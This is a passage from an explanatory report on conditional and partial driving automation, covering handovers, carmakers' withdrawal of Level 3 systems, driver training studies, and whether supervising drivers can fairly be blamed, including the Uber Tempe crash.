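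Research on drivers' skills supports skipping conditional automation. Calvert and colleagues wrote in 2018 that automated driving requires more skill in supervising and less in handling the vehicle, so drivers' skills no longer match those they need. Heikoop and other behavioural scientists on the Delft project compared the skills drivers need with the skills they have and found the largest mismatch around Level 3. They started from European standards for driving skills and road rules, and sorted what these require into three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as holding a lane, is automatic. Rule-based behaviour applies a known rule, such as giving way to traffic from the right. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning through an unfamiliar situation.

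As automation increases, drivers need less of the first two kinds and more of the third. At Level 3, for example, a driver on call in a traffic jam may not have steered for twenty minutes when the car hands over control because its software can't interpret a layout of cones. The driver then has to reason about a new situation when they are least prepared to.

Heikoop and colleagues based the comparison on published literature and standards, not tests of drivers, so it shows where drivers can be expected to struggle but not how many would fail. The mismatch also begins below Level 3, since a Level 2 driver already supervises more than they steer. The Delft researchers treated proper training as one component of meaningful human control, which suggests using training to correct the mismatch as well as avoiding it.

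### The handover that remains

A car that cleanly divides the driving between itself and the driver still has to hand control back where its operational design domain ends. When the car described in the white paper leaves the motorway, its driver needs to know about the rain, the traffic and the speed limit on the next road. Georges Massing of Mercedes-Benz told Dickmann (2026) that "at Level 4, you can sleep". Someone who has just woken up may be less fit to drive than a Level 3 user who has been reading while listening for a signal.

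A clean division of driving between the car and the human removes the deadline for taking over. A Level 4 car must be able to reach safety without help every time, so its designers could have it wait in a service area until the driver is ready, however long that takes.

Handovers happen more often when the system's operating domain is narrow. SlashGear's *Handing Over Control To Mercedes-Benz's Robot Chauffeur Brought Out Our Trust Issues* reports a test of Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system that Mercedes introduced for slow motorway traffic. The system switched off every couple of minutes because, as Mercedes intended, it did so whenever the traffic sped up. The driver had to put their hands on the wheel, and later press a sequence of buttons to restart it.

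Suppose a commuter spends 20 minutes in such traffic on each of 460 trips a year. At one handover every two minutes, that makes 4,600 handovers. A system that could drive the whole motorway stretch would need only one per trip, or 460. The number that go badly is:

bad handovers per year = handovers per year × share that go badly

If one handover in 10,000 goes badly, the jam system produces 0.46 bad handovers a year and the motorway system 0.046. The risk at each handover could therefore be up to ten times higher in the motorway system, perhaps because drivers had been asleep, before it produced as many bad handovers as the jam system. But this advantage comes from the wider domain, because a Level 3 system that covered the whole motorway would also need only 460 handovers a year. By this calculation, a wide domain is better at either level.

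### How close Level 3 can come to Level 4

How much depends on the person on call varies with what the car does when nobody responds, and the fourth step of the argument does not account for this. Under the United Nations rules, the car then stops itself, so the person matters mainly in cases such as a burst tyre or a failure that prevents the car from completing the stop. As engineers reduce the number of those cases, less depends on the person, and the objection to putting someone on call becomes weaker.

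Level 3 and Level 4 cars need much of the same hardware. WardsAuto reports that to turn its newest supervised system into a Level 3 system, Mercedes would mainly have to add fully redundant steering, braking and power supply. If one steering motor fails, another can then keep the car in its lane. A Level 4 car also needs this redundancy. Massing told Dickmann that letting people sleep also raises the requirements for safe operation and the fallback, so the remaining work may still be hard.

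This similarity can also support skipping Level 3. A manufacturer that has paid for a second steering motor might as well relieve the driver of the duty to take over. Either way, the advertised level is a crude guide for regulators, who would do better to ask what happens if the driver never responds. If the car always reaches a safe place, the division between car and driver is clear in practice, but a car that sometimes stops in a live motorway lane still needs somebody to be awake.

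### Drivers who want to decide for themselves

Some people may not want the system fully in charge, even if it is safe. *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) examines this objection. It starts from a 2020 report in which the European Commission's expert group holds that automated vehicles should protect people's capacity to decide about their movements and to pursue their own idea of a good life. These two aims can conflict.

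Driving involves moral choices, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or whether to wave a hesitant pedestrian across, and automation can take these choices away from the driver. Drivers may also want to choose their route for their own reasons, such as avoiding roads where they expect to be watched. A menu of preferences would give them some indirect influence, but Santoni de Sio and Fossa doubt that it would be enough. They conclude that respect for drivers' own decisions seems to favour conditional automation, in which, as they describe it, the driver shares control with the system.

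That description fits Level 3 poorly. While a Level 3 system is on, the standby driver has no more control over how much room the car gives a cyclist than a Level 4 passenger. The option to drive by hand protects the driver's choice, and the white paper's dual-mode car keeps that option. Level 3 has a small advantage here, because under SAE International's scheme a Level 3 system disengages as soon as the driver asks, while a Level 4 system may delay. The objection is much stronger against cars without a steering wheel. It also gives some support to Level 2 designs in which the driver and car steer together.

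The other aim favours full automation. People whose disabilities prevent them from driving cannot take over from the car either, so only a car that never needs a driver lets them travel independently. People who want to work during the journey or live further from their job also need such a car. But some people enjoy driving or distrust the technology. Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, concluded that the value of autonomy supports both models and that engineers will have to work with this ambiguity for now. He and Santoni de Sio later suggested looking beyond the SAE levels for designs that serve both aims.

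The two philosophers add that the public should be able to influence which kind of automation is developed, and for whom. If luxury carmakers lead development, they may design for wealthy, able-bodied drivers. So far, these carmakers have largely decided the fate of Level 3 in Europe, where they sold it as an option on their most expensive saloons.

### What carmakers did

At least one company gave up on handovers because of its own tests. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, lent employees cars that drove themselves on motorways. It told them to pay attention the whole time, but cameras in the cars recorded people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that this led the company to work only on cars that need no human help. Because the employees were supposed to supervise the cars, their behaviour is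 stronger evidence against Level 2 than against Level 3.

BMW also cited safety concerns at first when it withdrew its promise of Level 3 features in the electric iX, and it gave no new date (Fortune, 2021). At the time, Honda's Legend in Japan was a rare exception in a market of Level 2 systems. Mercedes began selling cars with Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022 and later brought the system to California and Nevada (Fortune, 2024). BMW changed course and launched Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series in March 2024. According to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, drivers could do other things while the system drove at up to 60 kilometres per hour, including in the dark.

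By the end of 2026 both companies had taken these systems out of their new models. The reasons that companies gave changed over time:

| When | Decision | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | BMW postpones Level 3 in the iX | Safety concerns |
| 2025 | Stellantis shelves its AutoDrive programme | High cost, complex validation, limited interest |
| Early 2026 | Mercedes leaves Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class | US regulation, too little value for customers |
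| Early 2026 | BMW drops Personal Pilot L3 from the revised 7 Series | Demand too low for a profit |

S&P Global (2026) counts the Stellantis decision and the two German withdrawals as commercial failures of systems that worked technically. BMW told reporters that demand was "not at a stage where we could be profitable", according to BMWBLOG. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that the company also cited limited benefit to customers, who had paid 6,000 euros for the option. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only up to 40 miles per hour and cost $2,500 a year. A commuter who used it for 20 minutes on each of 230 working days would have had 77 hours of use, at about $33 an hour.

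None of the explanations from 2026 mentions drivers who failed to take over, and Massing described customers' feedback on Drive Pilot as very positive. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that demand and profit are not the whole explanation and that BMW had managed the handover problem but not solved it, though this is the judgement of an analyst outside the company. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that Level 3 is unsafe. They do not show that it is safe either, because few cars had the system.

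However, cost and safety are hard to separate completely. Part of the price of Level 3 pays for redundant hardware and for testing rare situations, both meant to make the car safe without a watching driver. S&P Global also names liability as a main reason why Level 3 spreads more slowly than Level 2, because the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is on. A company that drops Level 3 to save money may be avoiding the work needed for a clean division between driver and system.

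### Retreat or pause

It is unclear whether Mercedes has given up Level 3 or only paused it. In June 2026 Massing told Dickmann, "No, we are not giving up on Level 3." He expected a new version that would work at up to 130 kilometres per hour and in more kinds of weather. In November the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said that Mercedes would skip Level 3 and go directly to Level 4, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). 新浪汽车's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进太超前，将绕过L3直攻L4* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company that launches a technology too early may have to reassess what customers need.

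Burzer's statement is more recent and he sits on the management board, but both reports are second-hand accounts of a media round table. BMW has kept its plans more flexible. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that the company cites weak demand but is continuing development.

Other carmakers are moving towards Level 3. In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 cars, from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox brand, for set roads at limited speeds. Volkswagen also plans to offer Level 3 in China, and General Motors intends to launch an eyes-off motorway system in the United States in 2028. In Europe the law is slowing adoption. S&P Global notes that countries must write the United Nations rules into national law before anyone can use such a car, and that only a few, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech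 Republic, have done so.

If the new systems cover whole motorways, they will avoid the constant switching that made Drive Pilot tiresome, and may therefore sell well. Good sales would show only that conditional automation is commercially viable.

### More supervision in the meantime

Customers who can no longer buy Level 3 are being offered Level 2 systems, with no clean division between the driver's role and the car's. Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights while the driver watches. Mercedes-Benz's *Point-to-point navigation* (2026) announces it for selected German cities by the end of 2026 and for the whole country by early 2027. Bierenkoven reports in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that selected Californian owners will get it in December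 2026 and all other US owners in spring 2027. BMW now offers hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 kilometres per hour, also with the driver watching.

Drive Pilot let drivers watch a film in a traffic jam, while its successor requires them to watch for failures that come without warning, among cyclists and pedestrians, where an error leaves less time to act. WardsAuto notes that the new system lacks the full back-up architecture of Level 3. In effect, the driver serves as the back-up in place of a second set of steering, brakes and power supply.

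Private owners could have to supervise their cars for a long time. In 2024 Mercedes's technology chief at the time expected Level 4 to reach consumers by 2030, but Burzer now expects production only after 2030. All About Industries' *Mercedes-Benz is Working on Fully Autonomous Private Cars* reports that other manufacturers doubt they can ever sell such cars to private customers at a profit. If they are right, driverless taxis will have a clear division of roles between human and machine, because they have no driver, while private owners will continue to supervise their cars.

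Carmakers can argue in response that a company can learn from millions of supervised kilometres before it removes the supervisor, and Mercedes presents its Level 2 system as the technical foundation for Levels 3 and 4. A Level 2 driver is also supposed to be looking at the road when something goes wrong. But the evidence on attention shows that drivers do this unreliably, and the company would be learning by relying on the kind of control that the argument against Level 3 rejects.

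Someone who accepts that argument should object to Level 2 at least as strongly. The third step counts against every design that needs a person to correct it, and a Level 2 driver has to do so constantly and without a signal. A consistent policy would keep people driving, with emergency braking and similar systems working in the background as Stanton proposed, until a car can drive a given stretch of road without a human driver. Drivers would lose the comfort of letting the car steer on long trips, and manufacturers would lose the product they now rely on for growth. S&P Global instead forecasts that advanced Level 2 will become the mainstream form of automation between 2026 and 2030.

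## Driver knowledge, training and licensing

If advanced Level 2 becomes mainstream, many more people will supervise a car without having learned how. Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues (2020) noted in *A practitioner's View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners* that drivers did not need to know anything about automated functions, and that only a handful of private companies taught the subject. Training seems to be the obvious remedy, though it can make drivers answerable for their cars only if it changes what they do on the road.

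### What a driver has to know

Under the tracing condition, a driver can be held responsible for a car only if they understand what it can do and their own role in what happens. For the supervising driver of a Level 2 car, this understanding has five parts, each involving both a fact and a skill.

| What the driver needs to know | As a fact | As a skill |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can do | It holds the lane and keeps its distance | Leaving it on when it can cope |
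| Where it fails | Its cameras work badly in fog | Switching it off before the fog |
| Which mode is on | A blue symbol means the car is steering | Noticing at once when the symbol goes out |
| How well they can step in | People miss more after a long watch | Recognising when they are too tired to supervise |
| What they answer for | The driver is responsible while the system is on | Watching the road even when nothing seems wrong |

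Most people could learn the facts from a booklet in an evening. The skills take practice, and a written test can't check them. The fourth row is easy to neglect because it concerns the driver, and no manual can include how quickly a particular owner will react.

### What owners believe about their cars

Most of the 1,018 people surveyed for *Driver perceptions of advanced driver assistance systems and safety* (Le Page, Millar and colleagues, 2019) learned to use their car's systems by trying them out on the road. *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which at least a quarter of buyers heard nothing from the salesperson about the assistance systems in their new car, and few buyers had tried the systems at the dealership.

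Many drivers either overlook automated functions their car has or overestimate what those functions can do, according to surveys and studies of everyday driving cited in *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A driver who does not know that the car can steer itself may be startled when the wheel moves. One who believes that it will brake for anything may stop watching the road, which is more dangerous.

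Product names add to the confusion, because carmakers give similar names to different functions and different names to similar ones. A name can also suggest that the driver has little to do. Eric Teoh of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested this in *What's in a name?* (2020), a survey of about 2,000 drivers. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. For each of the four other Level 2 system names, the figure was 33 per cent or less. Respondents heard only the names, so the survey measured what each name suggests to the public, not how owners behave.

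### Eleven driving examiners

In September 2018, Heikoop and colleagues discussed human control of automated cars for about two hours with eleven examiners from CBR, the Dutch driver licensing body. The examiners agreed that manufacturers were bringing assistance systems to market with too little instruction. Drivers often did not know, for example, that they did not have to brake at the first beep of a parking sensor. Others forgot to switch off adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, so the car accelerated on the exit ramp when they left a busy motorway.

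The examiners did not blame drivers or anyone else for this. They could not identify anyone in the chain of development whose job was to teach drivers, and they pointed out that training novices was not their own job. This matters for tracing because if nobody has a duty to teach drivers, an owner's ignorance may not trace back to anyone's failure. A drunk driver's incapacity, by contrast, traces back to the choice to drink.

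The examiners, who monitor learners for a living, also unanimously described monitoring as very demanding work that requires extensive training. They did not think it viable to train everyone to do it, and they urged designers not to make drivers monitor their cars. Santoni de Sio and colleagues add that the examiners thought the task required personal characteristics that not everybody has, and did not want it to become part of driver training.

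The examiners recommended abolishing Levels 3 and 4, which they believed would give drivers more monitoring to do. Under SAE International's definitions, however, drivers must monitor constantly at Level 2 but no longer have to at Level 3. The examiners' experience is therefore strongest as evidence against Level 2 systems, which are now spreading fastest.

They disagreed about how to train drivers. Some thought people could learn a system's behaviour only through repeated exposure, because its decisions come out of a "black box". Others wanted lessons to teach drivers to anticipate it step by step. Heikoop and colleagues cite some support for learning by experience. In a 2014 study by Larsson and colleagues, drivers who were used to adaptive cruise control responded faster to a potentially dangerous situation, but this advantage did not appear when the car was also steering.

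The findings come from the minutes of one evening meeting with eleven people and the lead researcher's memory of it. The participants' opinion on monitoring still deserves weight, because few other people have spent years watching someone else drive and deciding when to step in.

### Whether instruction changes decisions

Tracing requires a driver to understand the car, or at least to be in a position to understand it. If people who have read the information still can't tell when to take over, a carmaker has a weak argument that providing a manual puts every owner in that position.

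Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues tested this in *Should I take over?* (2019). They showed 28 people videos of a partly automated car driving through a city and asked them to press a button whenever they thought the car could no longer cope. Half had received information about what the system could do and where it would fail, but this did not appear to help them decide correctly. In their later paper, they add that a good score on the initial knowledge test did not predict how well people used the automation.

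In the 2020 experiment, they compared a brochure with a tutor built into the car. Nineteen people read the brochure for ten minutes before driving in a simulator. Another 19 received the same information while driving, from a recorded voice and pictures projected on the windscreen. The tutor introduced each function on an empty road, reminded the driver of relevant limits as a difficult situation approached, and commented afterwards. Both groups then drove twice more without it, after a ten-minute break and again two weeks later, when only 11 people from each group returned. The counts work out as follows:

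| Type of error | Group | First session | After ten minutes | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on when it could not cope | Brochure | 28% | 21% | 14% |
| | Tutor | 14% | 16% | 5% |
| System off when it could have coped | Brochure | 40% | 21% | 16% |
| | Tutor | 35% | 18% | 34% |

The tutor halved unsafe reliance in the first session, but in that session it also reminded drivers about fog just before they reached it, so the result combines learning with prompting. The later sessions are a better test of what drivers had learned. The difference in unsafe reliance was not significant in either later session alone, although in a model of all three sessions the odds of unsafe reliance were 1.8 times as high in the brochure group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.06 to 3.02).

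After two weeks, the tutor group also switched the system off unnecessarily about twice as often as the brochure group. Boelhouwer and colleagues call this under-trust. It is safer than over-trust, but the tutor may have taught people to be wary of the system more than to recognise when it would fail.

Later, larger trials have not settled the matter. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments with 60 people each. One varied the content of the training, and the other compared videos with training in a real car. Every kind of training increased knowledge, especially when it included feedback. In the simulator, however, no kind led to significantly better decisions about switching the system off where it would not work reliably. All participants had received some training before that drive, so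 the experiments can't show how untrained drivers would have done.

Training has had clearer effects on takeovers at Level 3, where the car signals the driver to take over. In 2018, Sportillo, Paljic and colleagues compared training with a virtual-reality headset, a simulator and a user manual, and found that the type of training affected how well people took over in a test drive (*Light Virtual Reality Systems for the Training of Conditionally Automated Vehicle Drivers*).

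Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed recent trial in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*. They divided 48 new drivers into three equal groups. One group learned only how to operate the system. A second group also studied crashes, the system's limits, distraction and the driver's legal liability. The third had all those lessons and then rehearsed takeovers four times with feedback. Everyone then worked on arithmetic or memory tasks until the car gave them 6 or 10 seconds' notice of roadworks or fog.

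Both groups with extra lessons took over about 0.8 seconds sooner than the basic group. A car travels about 27 metres in that time at 120 kilometres per hour, the road's speed limit. Rehearsal did not shorten takeover time further, but only the group that rehearsed kept significantly closer to the middle of the lane than the basic group, by an average of 11 centimetres.

Some of that gain may have come from drivers looking at the task screen less before the signal. Compared with the basic group, the share of time spent looking at it was 15 percentage points lower in the group that had only lessons and 23 points lower in the group that also rehearsed. The training had made them supervise the car, which Level 3 does not require. If they later stopped supervising, they might lose part of the benefit. The researchers tested them soon after the lessons, so the trial does not show whether the effect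 lasts.

### Limits or responsibilities

Researchers also disagree about what to teach. DeGuzman (2023) argues that listing a system's limits may be impractical because drivers would have too many to learn and remember. In a 2024 study by DeGuzman and Donmez, cited by Wang and colleagues, people taught about the driver's responsibility took over sooner than people taught about the system's limits. Teaching the limits could also make people, especially novices, less interested in using the system.

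*Trust rises, attention falls* (2026), a trial of brief lessons for Level 2 drivers, suggests another approach. Explaining how the system works may be more effective than describing its limits, Devdiscourse reports in *AI-powered driving systems may trigger complacency*. A driver taught to "take over in fog" may never think of that rule on a clear day, but one who understands what the cameras need might also be wary of low sun. Instruction did not fundamentally change how much drivers trusted the car, and Wang and colleagues also found no difference in trust between their groups.

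### Who could teach and test drivers

A driving test is the most familiar way to check competence, but a new test would take decades to reach every driver. If people drive for about 50 years, it would reach roughly 2 per cent of drivers a year, and after ten years four out of five would still not have taken it. SWOV considers targeted training, such as during driving lessons, very helpful, but reports that opinion is divided on changing the formal test.

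Examiners would also need to know what to look for. *Introducing ADAS Evaluation Into a Driving Exam*, a Delft thesis written with CBR's help, developed an assessment matrix for the use of driver assistance in the practical test. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) studied assessment for Level 3 in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* They seated experienced CBR assessors, who train new examiners, in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a screen in place of a windscreen. A hidden driver at the front acted as the automation in real traffic jams while the assessors thought aloud.

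The eight assessors whose recordings were usable generally kept watching the traffic and anticipating conflicts, although they were allowed to look away. Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that a test should judge how well someone manages the system as well as how they react to a takeover request. That standard may be too high, because the assessors were experts on a short drive and having to talk about the traffic gave them a reason to watch it. An examiner who failed candidates for reading at Level 3 would enforce a duty that the level is meant to remove. The examiners in 2018 also did not think training everyone for it was viable.

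Instruction at the point of sale would reach buyers just when they need it, but it would miss people who borrow or hire the car and many who buy it second-hand. Salespeople also have an interest in making the system sound capable.

An in-car tutor could reach all these drivers. Participants in the 2020 trial rated theirs 5.7 out of 7 for usefulness, but a researcher triggered its feedback by hand. A real tutor would have to recognise fog or missing lane markings by itself, and a car that can do that could often ask the driver to take over instead. The tutor would be especially useful for explaining failures that the car cannot detect, such as missing a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. Boelhouwer and colleagues suggest giving these explanations in similar but more common situations, so that drivers don't forget the rare ones.

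A separate licence or endorsement could require existing drivers to prove their skill in a simulator. Pilots need a separate qualification for each type of large aircraft, but an endorsement for each car model would be unworkable because cars vary too much. Heikoop and colleagues found 36 kinds of driver assistance listed on Wikipedia in December 2019, not counting differences between brands. A single endorsement for all Level 2 cars could cover only general skills, such as checking which mode is on, and drivers would have to learn the rest from the car itself.

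Software updates complicate every option, and only the in-car tutor could change with the car. A manufacturer could send a new lesson with the update and keep the function off until the driver completed it, but a driver who wants the function back has a reason to click through the lesson without reading it.

### What countries require

No widely agreed standard exists for training people to use driving automation. According to Wang and colleagues, China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025, after several fatal crashes, that require carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators recommends that driver education cover what the systems can do, how to switch them on and off, and the risk of relying on them too much. In 2021 the British transport ministry suggested training modules in the car, demonstrations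 at the point of sale and short guides for automated lane keeping.

In the Netherlands, Ellen Berends pointed out in a 2020 presentation that drivers were legally responsible in a new role for which they lacked knowledge, and that the driving test did not cover assistance systems. The European Union's 2025 driving licence directive requires driving tests to cover these systems, and member states have three years to write the change into national law. Bazilinskyy and colleagues still write that traditional training and examination do not cover the skills of understanding the system's performance and managing transitions of control.

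### Whether training closes the gap

Training can teach much of what is in the middle column of the table of what drivers need to know. It is less able to keep drivers watching when nothing happens, especially since they disengage more as they get used to a system, when their training is also least recent.

Training may also shift blame to drivers without giving them more control. Suppose a carmaker adds a ten-minute course that ends with drivers ticking a box marked "I understand that I am responsible at all times." If a driver catches 8 of 20 staged errors both before and after the course, the car is no safer, but after a crash the company can produce a record that the driver knew the risks and accepted them. Santoni de Sio and colleagues warn that drivers whose responsibility exceeds their ability may end up in what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame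 for a system they had little power to control.

Lessons about responsibility carry this risk even though they seem to work. In Wang and colleagues' trial, new drivers reacted 0.8 seconds sooner after learning about their legal liability. But that improvement does not justify holding drivers responsible for a failure that left them no time to act.

The best reply is that untrained drivers are even worse off, because they have the same legal duty but know less about how to meet it. Experience only partly makes up for the lack of training. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2022) followed new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control for six months. They came to understand the system better than people with only nominal training, but not as well as a highly trained group. Drivers who understood it better also tended to drive better. *Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems* likewise reports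 that drivers understand more after formal instruction than after trial and error alone.

Trial and error teaches drivers least about rare failures. In road tests that Zhang, Kim and Brennan cite, five Level 2 systems made an error such as leaving the lane or failing to slow down about once every 8 miles. An owner will soon learn to expect the common errors, but may not see the car fail to detect a stationary vehicle until it is about to hit one. Even a modest effect of training on such rare failures would be worthwhile. Ten minutes after the tutor switched off, its users made 12 errors of unsafe reliance, compared with 16 in the brochure group. The difference could be chance, but if it were real and lasted, the tutor would prevent a quarter of such errors.

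A licensing authority may therefore have good reason to require training without accepting a certificate as proof of control. It could ask the manufacturer to train a group of ordinary buyers, wait several months, then test how many of the car's failures they catch. If they still miss too many, the manufacturer would have to change the car, because these buyers would already have been trained.

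## Whether a supervising driver can fairly be held responsible

Even a well-trained driver will miss some of the car's failures, and one of those failures may kill somebody. The victim's family may then want the driver to go to prison, to explain what happened, or to pay compensation. These demands need different justifications, so a driver may fairly face one but not the others.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

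Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish culpability, accountability and active responsibility, and object to remedies that address only one. A new insurance scheme, for instance, could pay victims without anyone finding out why the car failed. For a supervising driver, it helps to use plainer names for these and to list liability to pay separately, because the law can impose it on someone who did nothing wrong.

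| Kind of responsibility | What it asks of the driver | What makes it fair |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take care | Prevent harm before it happens | The ability, time and authority to do so |
| Blame | Accept criticism or punishment | Knowledge of the risk and a real chance to act differently |
| Duty to explain | Say what happened and why | Access to the reasons for it |
| Liability to pay | Compensate the victim | A link to the harm and a way to spread the cost |

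Suppose a driver is watching the road with both hands on the wheel when the car swerves and hits a motorcyclist within half a second. Blaming the driver would be unfair, because they took care and could not have done more. They can describe the swerve but cannot explain it. Their insurer may still have to pay the motorcyclist. If the driver had been reading a message, the car would still have hit the motorcyclist, but the driver would have broken the duty to take care.

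### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her metaphor comes from the front of a car, which engineers design to crumple in a crash so that the people inside survive.

One of her cases is the Air France crash of 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. Much of the public discussion still centred on their mistakes. The metaphor describes where blame tends to go, but a particular operator may still deserve some of it. The pilots did make serious mistakes, and whether it was fair to blame them depends on how much they could have done.

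In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin considered a law that would make the user of an autonomous car liable for failing to watch the traffic and intervene. They argued that such a duty is legitimate only if people can fulfil it. If the user never had a real chance to intervene, they argued, saying that the user killed someone through inattention is a form of defamation.

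Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin were writing about cars that drive themselves completely, but the argument can be adapted to Level 2:

1. Blaming someone for not intervening is fair only if they had a real chance to intervene.
2. A driver has a real chance only if they are attentive when the car fails.
3. Ordinary people cannot stay attentive throughout long, uneventful drives.
4. Some drivers who fail to intervene therefore do not deserve blame for it.

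The third step is true, but it does not excuse every driver. The argument is a much better defence for a driver who was looking at the road and failed to recognise the car's error than for one who was looking at a screen, because the experiments on attention do not show that people are unable to leave a phone alone.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also thought that users could be made to pay for crashes without being blamed, provided that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. They reasoned that everyone who uses such a car takes much the same risk, and that the person whose car kills somebody was merely unlucky. If a million owners together had 20 crashes a year costing $5 million each, every owner would pay $100 a year, and the 20 whose cars crashed would not have to be treated as worse drivers than the rest.

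### What drivers can choose

The case for holding drivers responsible starts from the fact that they choose to switch the system on. They do it for their own comfort, and people outside the car bear part of the risk. Carmakers tell drivers to keep watching, and drivers can switch the system off whenever watching becomes too hard.

A warning gives the driver knowledge, but the third step above concerns ability. Telling people to stay alert for an hour does not enable them to do it. Neither does their agreeing to the duty, just as promising to lift a car with bare hands does not enable someone to lift it.

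The argument from choice works much better for distraction than for missed errors. A driver can avoid picking up a phone on every trip, tired or not, but nobody can reliably notice every error. It is therefore fair to blame drivers for picking up a phone, even if it is unfair to blame them for missing an error. Drivers use their phones more when the system is on, so the carmaker can foresee the temptation and shares responsibility for it, but the driver can still resist it.

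### When an earlier choice carries the blame

A driver who is looking at a phone when a pedestrian appears may be unable to react in time. Philosophers trace the driver's responsibility back to the decision to look at the phone, just as they trace a drunk driver's responsibility back to the decision to drink. Manuel Vargas pointed out in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often could not have foreseen what their earlier choice would lead to. This is a minor problem in the case of phones, because every driver knows why looking away from the road is dangerous.

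Tracing blame for a lapse back to a driver's earlier choice is harder to justify if that choice was only to switch the system on. A buyer who has never heard that attention fades during a long watch cannot foresee that theirs will. Drivers would also be responsible for every lapse, so Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's objection would never apply. The same reasoning can extend blame further back, to the company that chose to sell a system needing constant supervision.

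The earlier choice must also have made a difference. Some drivers would have missed the hazard even if they had been watching. If nobody ever catches a failure because of their phone, the share of phone users' misses that the phone caused is:

share caused by the phone = 1 − (share missed when watching / share missed when using a phone)

Suppose drivers using a phone miss 80 per cent of a car's failures, and drivers who are watching miss 30 per cent. The phone then caused 1 − 30/80, or about 63 per cent, of the phone users' misses. In another car, whose errors are harder to recognise, phone users might still miss 80 per cent but drivers who are watching might miss 60 per cent, so the phone caused only 25 per cent of the phone users' misses. A court that asks what is more likely than not would conclude that the phone caused a driver's miss in the first car but not in the second.

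Both drivers were equally careless in picking up the phone and deserve the same blame for taking that risk, but probably only the first deserves blame for the death. Prosecutors and juries have to make this distinction without knowing the percentages.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, adopted in November 2019, found fault with the operator, the company and the system.

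The system's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Fortune (2019), the system first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

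The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes. According to Bus & Motorcoach News, a camera inside the car recorded her looking away from the road for an extended period, towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The street was lit and dry. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

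The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. These descriptions can both be right, because Uber could have expected that some operators would not put their phones away, even though she was able to.

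Uber had done little to prevent this. Streetsblog (2019) reports that its Arizona test programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, and that five months before the crash the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A second operator might have noticed that the driver was not watching. The investigators listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

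Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber. The following year a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

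Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not anyone dies. In her plea, the operator therefore accepted responsibility for the risk she took, but this did not settle whether she was criminally responsible for the death. That outcome suits a crash with so many other causes, though she was still the only person convicted.

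### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike the operator Uber paid to watch the road, the person in the driver's seat in *Benavides v. Tesla* was a customer. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out what the two sides agreed on before trial.

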